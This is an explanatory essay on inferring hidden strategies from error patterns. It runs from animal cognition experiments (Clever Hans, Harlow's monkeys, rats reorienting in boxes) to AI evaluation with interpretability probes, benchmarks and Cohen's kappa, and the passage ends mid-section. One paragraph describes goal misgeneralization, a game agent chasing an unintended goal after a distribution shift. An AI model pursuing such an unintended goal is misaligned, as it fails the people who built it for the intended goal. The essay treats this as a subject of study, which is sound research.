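# Inferring a model's hidden strategy from the structure of its mistakes

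## How mistakes can tell strategies apart

Psychologists and researchers who study animal behaviour or artificial intelligence (AI) can watch what a system does, but they usually cannot see how it does it. Mistakes can reveal how systems differ, because two systems that reach the same right answers by different methods tend to go wrong on different cases.

A *strategy* is the procedure by which a system turns inputs into answers or actions, including the cues it relies on. Take two pupils who both write 56 for 7 × 8. One adds up eights; the other recites a times table from memory. A *success test* asks only whether a system solves a problem, and on such a test the two pupils get the same mark. When the adder slips, though, the likely answers are 48 or 64, one eight too few or too many. The reciter may well land somewhere else in the table, on 54 for instance. (48 and 64 are in the table too,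 so it is mainly the 54 that tells the pupils apart.)

Many different cognitive processes can generate the same behaviour. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call this the many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* treats it as a case of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits two hypotheses equally well and gives no ground for choosing between them. Collecting more right answers does not help if every candidate strategy predicts them. Accuracy does exclude some strategies, since nobody scores 95% on a long four-way multiple-choice test by guessing, but it cannot distinguish between strategies that would all produce the same score.

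### What to look at besides the score

Behaviour offers three further kinds of evidence: which items a system fails, which wrong answers it gives, and how its failures change when an experimenter changes the stimulus. The adder should do worse as the number of additions grows, and the reciter should do worse on the products it practised least. Cohen's kappa measures how far two systems' failures on the same items coincide beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The adder and the reciter also give different wrong answers, as with 48 and 54. If the teacher asks for 7 × 18, which is outside the table, the adder can still use its method, though more slowly, while the reciter has no memorised answer to give.

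That last question is a small *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now encounters. Some failures under distribution shift are due to incompetence. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system keeps its skills but pursues an unintended goal that led to the same behavior as the intended one during training. For example, a game-playing agent that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level still runs to the right when the coin is elsewhere.

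A *signature* is a pattern of errors, biases or limits that one candidate strategy predicts and its rivals do not. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, give an example from pigeons that had learned to put pictures of one, two and three shapes in ascending order. The birds could then order sets of up to nine shapes, and were faster and more accurate when the two numbers being compared were further apart. Memorising the training pictures would not explain why they found two against nine easier than eight against nine. Bastos and Taylor take the effect as a sign that pigeons represent numbers on an ordered scale.

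Often the two strategies give the same answer on nearly every ordinary item, so the experimenter has to build an item on which their answers differ. A *cue conflict* is a test item in which two cues that normally agree point to different answers. Suppose an animal chooses between tokens drawn unseen from two jars, where good tokens earn food and bad tokens earn nothing. One jar holds 40 good tokens and 20 bad ones, and the other holds 4 good and 10 bad. An animal that compares proportions picks the first jar, while an animal that avoids the larger number of bad tokens wrongly picks the second. With most pairs of jars, both animals would make the same choice. According to Bastos and Taylor, capuchin monkeys appear to avoid the bad tokens, while great apes and the kea, a New Zealand parrot, compare proportions.

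### An invented example, with numbers

In an invented example, four boxes stand in a ring. One box holds food, and the experimenter moves the food one box clockwise after each trial. An animal usually finds the food but makes 15 errors, and on each of those trials it could have chosen any of three wrong boxes.

Under strategy A the animal remembers where the food was and updates that memory between trials. When the update fails it returns to the previous box, so 80% of its errors land there. Under strategy B the animal sometimes forgets altogether and guesses, so each wrong box collects a third of the errors. In the experiment, 12 of the 15 errors go to the previous box. To compare the strategies, one works out how probable each makes that result and divides:

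(0.8¹² × 0.2³) ÷ ((1/3)¹² × (2/3)³) = 2.4¹² × 0.3³ ≈ 986

Each error at the previous box multiplies the odds in favour of A by 2.4, and each error elsewhere multiplies them by 0.3. Together, the 15 mistakes favour A over B by about 986 to 1. This figure assumes that the errors are independent, and a single streak of related errors would make it too high. It also doesn't account for how plausible A was to begin with. Someone who had thought B a thousand times likelier than A would now be roughly undecided.

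The more serious problem is a strategy missing from the comparison. Suppose that under strategy C, the animal correctly works out where the food is but tends to stop one box short on its way round the ring. Since the food always moves one place clockwise, one box short is the previous box. If C also puts 80% of its errors there, it fits the data as well as A, and the odds between them are 1 to 1. Five hundred more errors from the same experiment would not change those odds. Even if C predicted 70%, the odds would favor A by only about 1.5 to 1.

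Moving the food two places between trials would distinguish A from C. Errors under A would fall on the box opposite, while errors under C would still fall one box short. The test is easy to run, but only someone who has thought of C has a reason to run it.

### Signature testing and a longer list of hypotheses

Taylor and colleagues propose centring experiments on the search for errors, biases and other patterns instead of on success, an approach they call signature testing. Taylor (2015), in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, had already argued that more than a century of comparing species by success had produced much debate and little progress. Vonk (2020), in *Twenty years after folk physics for apes*, credits Daniel Povinelli's 2000 book on chimpanzees with teaching the field to ask about mechanisms.

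The philosopher Marta Halina's *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (2022) gives the fullest argument for the other half of the programme, the longer list. Halina starts from a common rule in animal research, that researchers should rule out associative learning before crediting an animal with causal reasoning. Associative learning is the process by which an animal learns that one event or action goes with another. Her case study is an experiment by Amanda Seed and colleagues, in which eight rooks each had to get food out of a transparent tube with one working trap and one decoy. In one version of the tube the food slid over the top of the decoy, and in the other it fell through the decoy and the bird could eat it. Seven of the eight birds learned the version they started with, and all seven then solved the other.

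So the rooks were not following a rule specific to one tube, but they could have solved both by avoiding the hole with a black disc at the bottom. Seed's team built two more tubes, without the disc and with no single useful cue in common, and gave each bird 20 trials on each. Of the seven rooks, only Guillem solved both new tubes. The other six succeeded on the first pair and failed on the second, as they would if they had learned to avoid the disc.

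Halina points out that a richer kind of associative learning would explain Guillem's behaviour as well as causal reasoning would. Several biologists hold that nearly all vertebrates can associate novel combinations of stimuli, and events some time apart. Crows and their relatives spend much of their youth handling objects, which exposes them to highly reliable regularities: solid things do not pass through each other, and unsupported things fall. A bird with that history should learn these regularities more readily than arbitrary cues such as a barrier's colour, which doesn't reliably predict anything, and could apply them to a new tube.

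Halina thinks it would be a mistake to respond by designing yet another control to exclude the richer kind of learning as well. Ruling out one explanation supports another only if they are the only two possibilities, and Taylor and colleagues call the step from "not associative learning" to "human-like reasoning" the "not-A-then-B error". One alternative, suggested by Seed's team, is that Guillem might understand solidity but not gravity, two concepts that seem to be separate in early childhood. Another is that association might supply causal information that some other process then combines. These hypotheses are more useful than "causal reasoning" because we can use them to predict where a bird should fail. A rook that understood only solidity, for example, should make its errors on problems where food has to fall.

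A list of signatures can also end up unintentionally testing success instead of strategy. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through interactive behavioural experiments, scores 39 signatures. It classes 33 as capacities, meaning that a normative model of the task (a model of how one ought to do it) predicts the same pattern that people show. The other six are biases, such as tit-for-tat reciprocity in repeated games. An agent that lacks a capacity signature is performing worse, and one that shows it has performed well, which many different strategies might achieve. The six biases are therefore probably more useful for telling good strategies apart than their number suggests.

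### Are signatures any better off?

Signatures are behaviour, so the many-to-one problem applies to them too. Razavi, in *Old ideas, new twist*, doubts that signature testing can overcome the stronger version of the problem, and argues that some of the more conclusive ape studies were already narrowing the hypotheses in this way before the approach had a name. Gamboa (2023), in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, similarly argues from mathematical modelling that even if a model of a process fits an organism's behaviour, the fit alone is not strong evidence that the process is there. Strategy C above is an example. Halina reasonably says that organisms with the same mechanisms should show similar patterns of error, but similar patterns do not imply the same mechanisms.

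Researchers who compare birds and primates disagree about what the evidence shows. Bastos and Taylor thought it was unclear whether anyone had tested enough to say if species think in qualitatively different ways. In *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, published the same year, Colombo and Scarf (2020) took the signature evidence to support the view that pigeons, monkeys and chimpanzees solve tasks similarly.

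Signatures can support a hypothesis about a model's strategy without proving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as weakly or strongly diagnostic, depending on how many hypotheses they exclude, and a good hypothesis has to account for all of them at once. Bastos and Taylor recommend combining several signatures, within a task or across tasks. If three independent signatures each favour strategy A over a rival by 10 to 1, together they favour it by 1,000 to 1. But no amount of behavioural evidence can rule out a rival that makes the same predictions as A on every test anyone can devise.

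Researchers can also look inside an artificial neural network. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of a network's internal activations and weights to find out how it computes its outputs, for example by tracing which parts carry a digit from one column of a sum to the next. Suppose a network had learned the task with the four boxes. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, might recover the food's previous location. This would support strategy A but not be decisive, because researchers can decode a feature that contributes little to what the network does, as Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. An *internal intervention* can test whether the feature matters by changing or removing part of the activations and observing how the behaviour changes. If the experimenter overwrote the stored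 location with that of another box and the errors moved to that box, this would be evidence against strategy C.

### Failures that come from the test

All of this assumes that the errors come from the way the system handles the task under study, but they may come from the test. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance from competence in terms that don't presuppose a human mind. *Performance* is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and *competence* is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers judging language models readily allow for good performance without competence, as when a student cheats, but seldom for poor performance despite competence, as when a student who knows the material panics.

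Dogs do badly on one test of whether an animal can keep track of a hidden object. An experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Early studies concluded from the dogs' errors that they could not track hidden objects. Later work, described by Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, found that the dogs made these errors because the container distracted them and they tracked it instead of the reward. Other measures suggest that dogs do understand that hidden objects persist.

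One safeguard is a baseline, an easier task with the same incidental demands. New Caledonian crows did poorly at finding food that a person had visibly moved, which looks like a failure of self-control. After training in following human hands, they did about as well as great apes. Bastos and Taylor use such cases to argue that an animal should pass a baseline before anyone interprets its failure on the real test. They also suggest that a failure with the closed container is more telling if the animal has passed a version in which the reward stays in view as it moves. The dogs show the limit of baselines. A baseline exposes only the faults it shares with the test, so one without a container cannot reveal that the container is the problem.

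Language models have incidental demands of their own. They read text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token while a longer one is split in awkward places. Voudouris and colleagues note that models perform much better on large sums when researchers reduce this problem. Millière and Rathkopf describe a grammar test in which researchers compared the models' probabilities for "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Models often did better on this comparison than when a prompt asked which sentence was better, which required them to make an explicit judgment as well as know the grammar. A limit on computation can have the same effect. A model that fails a problem when it must answer immediately may solve it after writing out intermediate steps.

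Researchers can disagree about whether a demand is incidental. Language models did well on letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but Lewis and Mitchell found that they did worse when the puzzle used a scrambled alphabet. They inferred that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models of the time did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Both sides accept that the models made these errors. The score cannot settle the dispute, but the kind of error might. A solver that grasps the analogy but miscounts should miss the right answer by only a letter or two, and should do well again when it has help with counting.

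Millière and Rathkopf add a complication particular to networks, which can hold several strategies at once. Small networks trained on modular addition (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) can form a general method while still holding memorised answers that interfere with it. The memorised answers disappear only later in training. Other networks keep using several methods in parallel even after they have mastered the task. The errors of such a network may therefore come from a mixture of strategies, in which case there is no single strategy to infer.

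## Animal experiments: rats, monkeys and Clever Hans

Animal researchers faced most of these difficulties long before anyone tested neural networks. In four of their best-known lines of experiment, at least two strategies could explain the animals' success on the task, and the experimenters used the animals' failures to choose between them.

### Clever Hans

In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Hans appeared to read, spell, do sums and name musical notes, mostly by tapping a hoof. His owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, believed Hans understood the questions. The rival explanation was that someone present was giving away the answers, knowingly or not. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* reports the tests that distinguished between these explanations.

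The main method was to compare Hans's answers when the questioner knew the answer with his answers when nobody present did. When an experimenter held up number cards that none of the people could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the sums.

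Hans's wrong answers also suggest that he wasn't counting. On a counting frame with seven balls pushed to one side, he tapped 9 and later 14, and for six balls he tapped 12 and later 10. A horse that could count but sometimes slipped should mostly miss by one or two. In one series with von Osten as questioner, Hans answered the cards 8, 4, 7, 10 and 3 with 14, 8, 9, 17 and 9 taps. Every answer was too high, as one would expect of an animal that keeps tapping until something makes it stop. He didn't always overshoot, though. Asked to recall the number eight, he tapped 5, 6, 4 and 6. Even some of his right answers were weak evidence of ability. He tended to tap three times whatever the question, so he would sometimes have been right when the answer was three. He also named the right day of the week for 4 dates out of 14, but his keeper was standing by and knew those four.

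So Hans needed somebody who knew the answer. Von Osten thought this was because the horse's hearing was so acute that he could hear a question spoken only in the mind. To test this, he blocked the supposed sound in 20 tests, for instance with lined ear-muffs, and Hans failed 95% of them. In 28 other tests he left the sound a way through, and Hans passed them all. These results were weak evidence for the theory, because von Osten asked the questions himself and knew in advance which tests Hans ought to fail. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans gave some correct answers with his hearing supposedly blocked, and did just as well when his questioner had not thought the question.

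Hans's accuracy depended on seeing the questioner. With large blinders on, he was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort does not explain the difference. Pfungst counted 11 further tests separately as "undecided" because nobody could tell whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner.

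With the much smaller blinders that von Osten first supplied, 39 of 108 tests fell into this third, undecided category. Hans was right in 72% of them, but in only 24% of the 25 tests in which he definitely could not see. Anyone who counted the undecided tests as blindfolded ones, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans answered correctly about half the time without seeing anybody.

The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unintentionally jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst concludes that Hans could not read, count or calculate. The tests show that he was not counting when he gave his answers. As far as anyone could tell, he never looked at the objects. The tests are weaker evidence about what a horse could learn if it had never been given a cue, since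 an animal with a reliable signal has no reason to count.

### Sorting a monkey's errors

An animal learning to choose between two objects could be following any of many rules, and early in training its score is often near 50%. In 1932 the psychologist I. Krechevsky argued that animals with such scores are often behaving systematically rather than guessing. Before his rats solved a problem, they went through periods of systematic behaviour, such as always taking the alley on the left, which he called "hypotheses". If the correct side varies at random, a rat that always goes left scores 50%, the same as a rat that guesses. But a guessing rat would go left twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

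Harry Harlow later gave rhesus monkeys 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects and food under one of them. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reviews this work and what followed. The monkeys could only guess on the first trial of each problem, so the second trial was the first that could show learning. They chose correctly on 52% of second trials over the first 8 problems, and on more than 90% over the last 112. They had become better at learning. To find out why, Harlow examined the errors that disappeared as they improved and sorted them into four "error factors".

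| Error factor | What the monkey does | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus perseveration | Keeps choosing the same wrong object | Runs of consecutive errors |
| Differential cue | Confuses the rewarded object with the side it was on | Extra errors when the correct object first changes sides |
| Position preference | Keeps choosing one side | Consistent choices of that side, wherever the correct object is |
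| Response shift | Tries the other object after a success | Extra errors after a rewarded choice, compared with after an unrewarded one |

A single error usually fits more than one row. Suppose the food is under a red cup. On the first trial the red cup is on the left, and the monkey picks it and eats. On the second trial the red cup is on the right, and the monkey picks the blue cup on the left. It may always prefer the left, it may have concluded from the first trial that the food is on the left, or it may be curious about the blue cup. To separate these explanations, the experimenter needs comparable trials on which the red cup stays on the left. A curious monkey should still pick the blue cup on those trials, while the other two should pick the red one. If the first reward came on the right instead, a monkey that always prefers the left would still tend to go left, and one that had learned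 from the reward would go right.

Because the factors are differences between kinds of trial, the choice of measure can change the result. Harlow reported that differential cue errors declined with practice. Davis, McDowell and Thorson agreed that their number fell, but found, if anything, a rise in the ratio of errors on trials where the object had moved to errors on trials where it had not. These findings can both be true. In an invented case, a monkey's errors fall from 30 to 6 on trials where the object had moved and from 20 to 3 on trials where it had not. The ratio rises from 1.5 to 2, so a larger share of the remaining errors come from confusing object and side.

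Some of the later work in Medin's review tests two strategies against each other more directly. Riopelle gave monkeys six problems a day for 63 days, and the sixth repeated an earlier pair of objects with the food now under the other one. At first the monkeys got the opening trial of these reversals wrong 80% of the time, because they went back to the object that had been rewarded before. By the end they got it wrong 60% of the time. Riopelle thought that they had learned to stop carrying old solutions over to new problems. They may instead have been learning to switch whenever familiar objects came back. A monkey that carries nothing over should level off at 50% errors, whereas one that switches can do better than chance. In a later experiment one rhesus monkey did significantly better than chance, which carrying nothing over could not explain, though this was only one animal.

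Apparent successes needed the same scrutiny. Bessemer found that after 24 hours, experienced monkeys remembered some problems well and seemed to forget only those on which their first choice had been wrong. This pattern may have little to do with memory. A monkey presumably first chooses the object it likes, and if that object is correct, the monkey will choose it again the next day whether or not it remembers anything. When Bessemer removed the choice by presenting a single object on the first trial, the difference disappeared.

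The error factors describe what hindered the monkeys, but they are less helpful for explaining what the monkeys did once they were good at the task. By then the monkeys were making fewer than one error in ten on the second trial, which left few errors to classify. The obvious candidate is "stay with an object that was rewarded, drop one that wasn't". Medin argues that monkeys may instead generalise what they have learned about expected rewards from one problem to another, without any complex abstraction.

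### A rat in a rectangular box

Errors are easier to interpret when a strategy predicts one particular wrong answer. The psychologist Ken Cheng found an example in 1986. Margules and Gallistel (1988) describe his procedure in *Heading in the rat* before repeating it. Cheng let a rat find food at a random spot in a rectangular box, 120 by 60 centimetres, and eat some of it. He took the rat out for 75 seconds, then put it into a second, identical box, turned to a random angle, with food buried at the same spot. Because the food was now in a second box, the rat could not have marked the place with its scent. Cheng moved the rat in total darkness so that it would lose its sense of direction and have to get its bearings from the box.

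Each corner of the box had its own panel, which differed from the others in brightness, texture, smell and pattern of pinhole lights. One of the long walls was white and the other walls were black. A rat that used any of these cues should dig in the right place, while one that had forgotten where the food was should dig anywhere. But a rat that remembered only the shape of the box could not tell the correct corner from the diagonally opposite one, because a rectangle looks the same after half a turn. If the food was near a corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, the opposite corner had the same arrangement. Such a rat should dig at the correct spot half the time and at the opposite spot the other half. Cheng and Newcombe, in *Geometry, Features, and Orientation in Vertebrate Animals*, call a search at the opposite spot a rotational error.

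Cheng's rats dug at one of these two spots about 80% of the time, and about half of those digs were at the wrong one. Rotational errors also show that the rats remembered quite a lot, because, as Cheng and Newcombe point out, a rat that ignored the lengths of the walls or could not tell left from right would confuse all four corners instead of two.

Margules and Gallistel tested whether the errors depended on the rats being disoriented. Some rats seemed able to smell the buried food, an unintended cue, so the researchers buried an odourless plastic checker instead, after teaching the rats that finding it brought cereal. In a lit room, with the second box exactly where the first had been, seven rats dug correctly 79% of the time and made rotational errors only 4% of the time. They did no better with corner panels than without them, so they probably used the room to orient themselves.

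Five of the rats went on to a version in which they could use only the box. They spent the delay on a slowly turning platform in the dark, and the box had a cover that hid the room. Out of 150 digs, 53 were at the correct spot, 47 at its rotational equivalent and 50 somewhere else. Random digging would have put about 15 at each of the two spots. Perhaps, the experimenters had thought, Cheng's rats distrusted the panels because to a disoriented animal they seem to move about. But two of these five had already spent weeks in boxes whose panels visibly stayed put, and they confused the two ends as often as the rest. (With only two such rats, a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.)

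In another of Cheng's experiments, the food was always in the same corner, and the rats learned to prefer that corner to its opposite. Cheng then removed the panel at the food and the one diagonally opposite. The two remaining panels still distinguished one end of the box from the other, yet the rats went to the wrong one of the two bare corners half the time. They had used the panel at the food to mark its location, rather than using the panels to work out which way they were facing. A test that measured only their success at finding the food would have missed this difference.

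Cheng (2022), in *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators*, contrasts this kind of work with "success-based animal cognition", which aims to show what an animal can do. Earlier experiments with mazes of radiating arms had shown that rats succeed by remembering places. The rotational error gave some idea of what those memories contained.

### The dispute over a geometric module

Cheng explained the errors with a *geometric module*, a specialised process that works out an animal's heading from the shape of its surroundings and ignores everything else. The errors show only that the rats relied on some property that the two opposite spots share. Position relative to the shape of the whole box is one such property. *The Developmental Trajectories of Children's Reorientation to Global and Local Properties* describes two other possibilities. An animal might remember only that the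 food was at the left end of a long wall, or it might store a snapshot of the view from the food and move until its current view matches. Either strategy would send it to the diagonally opposite corner as often as to the correct one. Miller and Shettleworth (2007) showed that a model of ordinary associative learning also reproduces many of the findings.

Researchers therefore looked for situations in which these explanations disagree. *Spatial cognition and the avian hippocampus* describes an experiment that replaced the walls with a flat rectangle drawn on the floor. If chicks matched images, they should have done about as well as before, but they searched at random, although they could find their way by raised borders. Children and adults do not seem to use the single-wall rule. In *The representation selection problem*, Duval (2019) argues that the module remains a better explanation than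 view matching.

Evidence has accumulated against the strong claim that animals ignore everything except shape. Rats made no systematic rotational errors in one rectangular swimming pool, but made many in the same enclosure without water. Pigeons that learned to peck at a corner of a rectangle on a touchscreen could use coloured symbols in the corners. When the experimenters made all the symbols the same colour, the birds chose the correct corner 42% of the time, the opposite corner (a rotational error) 34%, and the other two corners 24% between them. Rotational errors made up 58% of their mistakes, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong corners. The pigeons had therefore learned the shape as well as the symbols, which their correct answers alone would not have revealed.

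Lee, Austen and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct and combined responses to environmental geometry and features*, revisited Cheng's original question using a box of the same size and a simpler cue, one striped wall. They recorded where disoriented animals spent their time when no food was present. Rats favoured the two corners that fitted the shape of the box, but also tended to prefer the correct corner to its opposite. Chicks did not distinguish between the two. The chicks could see the stripes, because six that were given food for using them then spent 92% of a test on the striped side.

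A further test in a square box suggests how the rats used the wall. When the food had been at a striped corner, they spent 72% of their time at the two striped corners but did not tell left from right. When it had been at a black corner, they spent 46% of their time at the black corners, about chance level. The rats seem to have used the stripes to mark a nearby goal rather than to work out direction, which resembles what Cheng found when he removed the panels. Lee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the case for the strong module but leave room for separate computations of shape and features.

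The older and newer results may conflict less than they appear to. In the 2020 experiment, the median rat spent 36% of its time at the correct corner and 24% at the opposite one, a preference of 60 to 40. Margules and Gallistel's rats divided their digs between the two spots 53 to 47, but with only 100 digs, a true preference of 60 to 40 is hard to rule out. Their non-significant difference therefore doesn't show that rats ignore features. The rats in the 2020 experiment also came from a strain with better eyesight.

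### Place or turn

How the brain reorients in this way is still largely unknown, according to *Distinct neural mechanisms for heading retrieval and context recognition in the hippocampus*. For a simpler problem, researchers have silenced parts of the brain to check a strategy inferred from behaviour.

Suppose a rat in a cross-shaped maze always starts from the south arm and always finds food in the west arm. It soon learns to go there, but it may have learned either where the food is or to turn left. Every trial from the south arm is compatible with both explanations. Psychologists argued about this for decades, with Edward Tolman and his colleagues holding that rats learn places and followers of Clark Hull holding that they learn responses.

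Starting the rat from the north arm creates a cue conflict, because the two strategies now lead to different arms. A rat that has learned the place turns right, into the west arm, while one that has learned the turn goes left as usual, into the east arm. Neither choice is exactly a mistake, since the rat was never taught which rule to follow.

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of hippocampus or caudate-nucleus with lidocaine*, gave rats this test on days 8 and 16, after one and two weeks of training. Just before each test, they injected saline or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily blocks nearby neural activity. The injections went into the hippocampus, which earlier work had linked to spatial memory, or the caudate nucleus, a deeper structure involved in habits.

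| Injection before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Place | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

The rats given saline switched from one strategy to the other with practice, even though training had rewarded the same journey throughout. An experimenter who tested only on day 8 would have sided with Tolman, and one who tested only on day 16 with Hull. This may partly explain why the earlier argument went on so long.

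The bottom row shows that rats still remembered the place on day 16, which could not be inferred from normal rats because they turned. Rats with a silenced caudate nucleus went to the place, so the habit had been overriding the memory. On day 8, rats with a silenced hippocampus showed no preference, which suggests that the habit was not yet strong enough to take over. A test of this kind identifies the strategy that controls behaviour at the time, but the animal may have learned another that it is not using.

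*Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes the two possibilities as place information and a specific body turn, but "place" covers several strategies that the maze alone does not distinguish. A rat that had learned to head west or approach a window beyond the west arm would also count as a place learner. Sliding the whole maze sideways in the room would help separate these strategies. The injections don't separate them, because they show that the behaviour depends on a brain region but not what that region computes. The same caution applies to interventions inside a neural network, although the experimenter can target something much smaller than a brain region.

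### Design rules, and how they carry over to AI

Each of these experiments tested what the animal would do if one thing were different. Heyes and Dickinson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, made this a requirement in 1990. They argued that to identify the mental states behind an action, researchers have to determine what the animal would have done in circumstances that differed in certain specifiable ways. They meant this as an argument for studying animals in the laboratory rather than observing them in the wild. It applies at least as well to computer systems, whose circumstances are easier to vary.

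Voudouris and colleagues want researchers to apply the methods of comparative cognition to AI. They worry about tests that suit a system badly, as with the dogs and the moving container, and about tests that a system can pass by an easier method than the one intended. Their modern parallel to Clever Hans is the image classifier that recognises objects very accurately until someone alters the pictures in ways a person cannot see. A classifier finds its cue in the pictures, whereas Hans took his from the questioner, so the experimenter has to change the pictures rather than keep the questioner ignorant of the answer.

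**Unintended cues.** *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026), a set of maze tests for language models, shows how easily unintended cues get into an experiment. It turns nine classic rodent experiments into maps made of text characters and scores models by how often they succeed. One of the nine is the Morris water maze, in which a rat swims in cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface, and on later trials has to remember where the platform was. In the text version, a symbol on the map marks the "hidden" platform. Bugaud reports that a simple program that reads the map and walks to any visible goal succeeds every time on such tasks. A language model still has to discover that the symbol is worth reaching, but after that it no longer needs to remember a place. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials across the nine tasks, above a rough rodent average of 78.9%. The model does well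 on these tasks, but the score doesn't show whether it solves them in anything like the way a rat does. Deleting the symbol would test whether the model relies on it, much as large blinders tested whether Hans relied on what he could see.

Language models can also get hidden help from their training data, which may contain the answers. The published version of a famous experiment is therefore a poor test, much as von Osten was a poor questioner because he knew the answers. An item the experimenter has just invented is closer to the trials in which nobody present knew the answer.

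**Probe trials without reward.** An animal that finds food during a test can learn from it, so by the tenth trial the experimenter may be measuring what the animal learned during the test. Lee and colleagues left the food out for this reason. They also note that some researchers, in a disputed view, hold that repeated reward at a fixed corner brings in general learning processes, which then mask how an animal gets its bearings without training. A language model with fixed weights has an advantage here because it can take the same test a thousand times in separate conversations and carry nothing over. Within one conversation, though, it can learn from feedback much as a rat does. CheeseBench deliberately gives models reward signals and lets them keep notes, which suits a study of learning. To find out what a model had learned by a given point, an experimenter would withhold the reward at that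 point and look at the model's next choice.

Transfer tests change a task to distinguish between strategies that would all succeed on the original. In a blog post on AI evaluation, Voudouris uses a story from the nineteenth-century naturalist George Romanes about a cat that opened a door by hanging on the handle and pressing the latch with a paw. If the cat understood latches, it should be able to open a slightly different door. If it was copying people, it needed people to copy. If it had learned by trial and error, a new design would probably stop it, and if it had tied its actions to the colour of the door, repainting the door might be enough to stop it.

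Voudouris applies the same reasoning to a test of whether language models can work out what other people believe. In the story, a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag full of popcorn without looking inside. Several models answered correctly that the character would expect chocolate. When the experimenter made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, the models still answered chocolate. That was the right answer to the familiar story, so the mistake is more informative than a random one. Those were early models, and their failure doesn't show how current ones behave. The design is still good, because a system that tracks what the character can see will give a different answer from one that has learned how such stories usually go.

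**Several tests that can fail for different reasons.** Even that result has more than one explanation. A model might understand beliefs but overlook the word "transparent", or fail to connect it with being able to see the contents. Pfungst's two main tests of Hans show how to deal with this. Blinders might have upset the horse, but he wore none when he failed to read the cards, and a problem with the cards would not explain his failure with blinders. For the bag, one could first ask the model what the character can see, and then try a version in which the bag is opaque and the character looks inside before reading the label. If the model said that the character could see popcorn but believed the bag held chocolate, and made the same mistake with the opaque bag, an overlooked word would no longer explain its answers.

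## Error consistency: do people and image classifiers fail on the same pictures?

Pfungst and Harlow studied an animal's errors to find out what it was doing. Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, often want to compare two systems, for example to learn whether a neural network recognises a cat the way a person does. Accuracy on clear photographs doesn't help much, because both are right about 96% of the time. Researchers can instead show both the same difficult pictures and check whether they fail on the same ones.

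Researchers call the overlap in errors beyond what chance would produce *error consistency*. They usually measure it with Cohen's kappa (κ), which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between people who sort the same cases into categories.

### Calculating kappa

Researchers first mark each observer right or wrong on every picture. The observed agreement is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gave, so mistaking a cat for a dog counts the same as mistaking it for a truck.

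Some agreement will occur by chance. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right on most pictures even if they have nothing else in common. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is the probability that both are right plus the probability that both are wrong:

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the difference between perfect agreement and chance:

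κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. A negative kappa means they tend to fail on different pictures.

Suppose two observers each get 80 pictures out of 100 right. Both are right on 72 and both are wrong on 12, so they agree on 84%. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to fail together on only 4 pictures, and their expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

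Suppose that one observer is right on 95 pictures and the other on 70. The expected agreement is again 0.68. Even if the second observer is wrong on all 5 pictures that the first gets wrong, they still disagree on 25 others, so the observed agreement cannot exceed 0.75. Kappa is then at most 0.07 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.22. In general, the observed agreement cannot exceed 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies. If only one observer makes errors, kappa is 0, and if neither does, it is undefined.

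### The 2020 comparison of people and networks

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used kappa to compare people with 16 convolutional networks, then the standard type of image classifier. All the networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The human answers came mostly from an earlier experiment in which ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair.

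The images included 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 cue-conflict pictures, which combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Naming the shape counted as correct. The human data for ordinary photographs came from two people.

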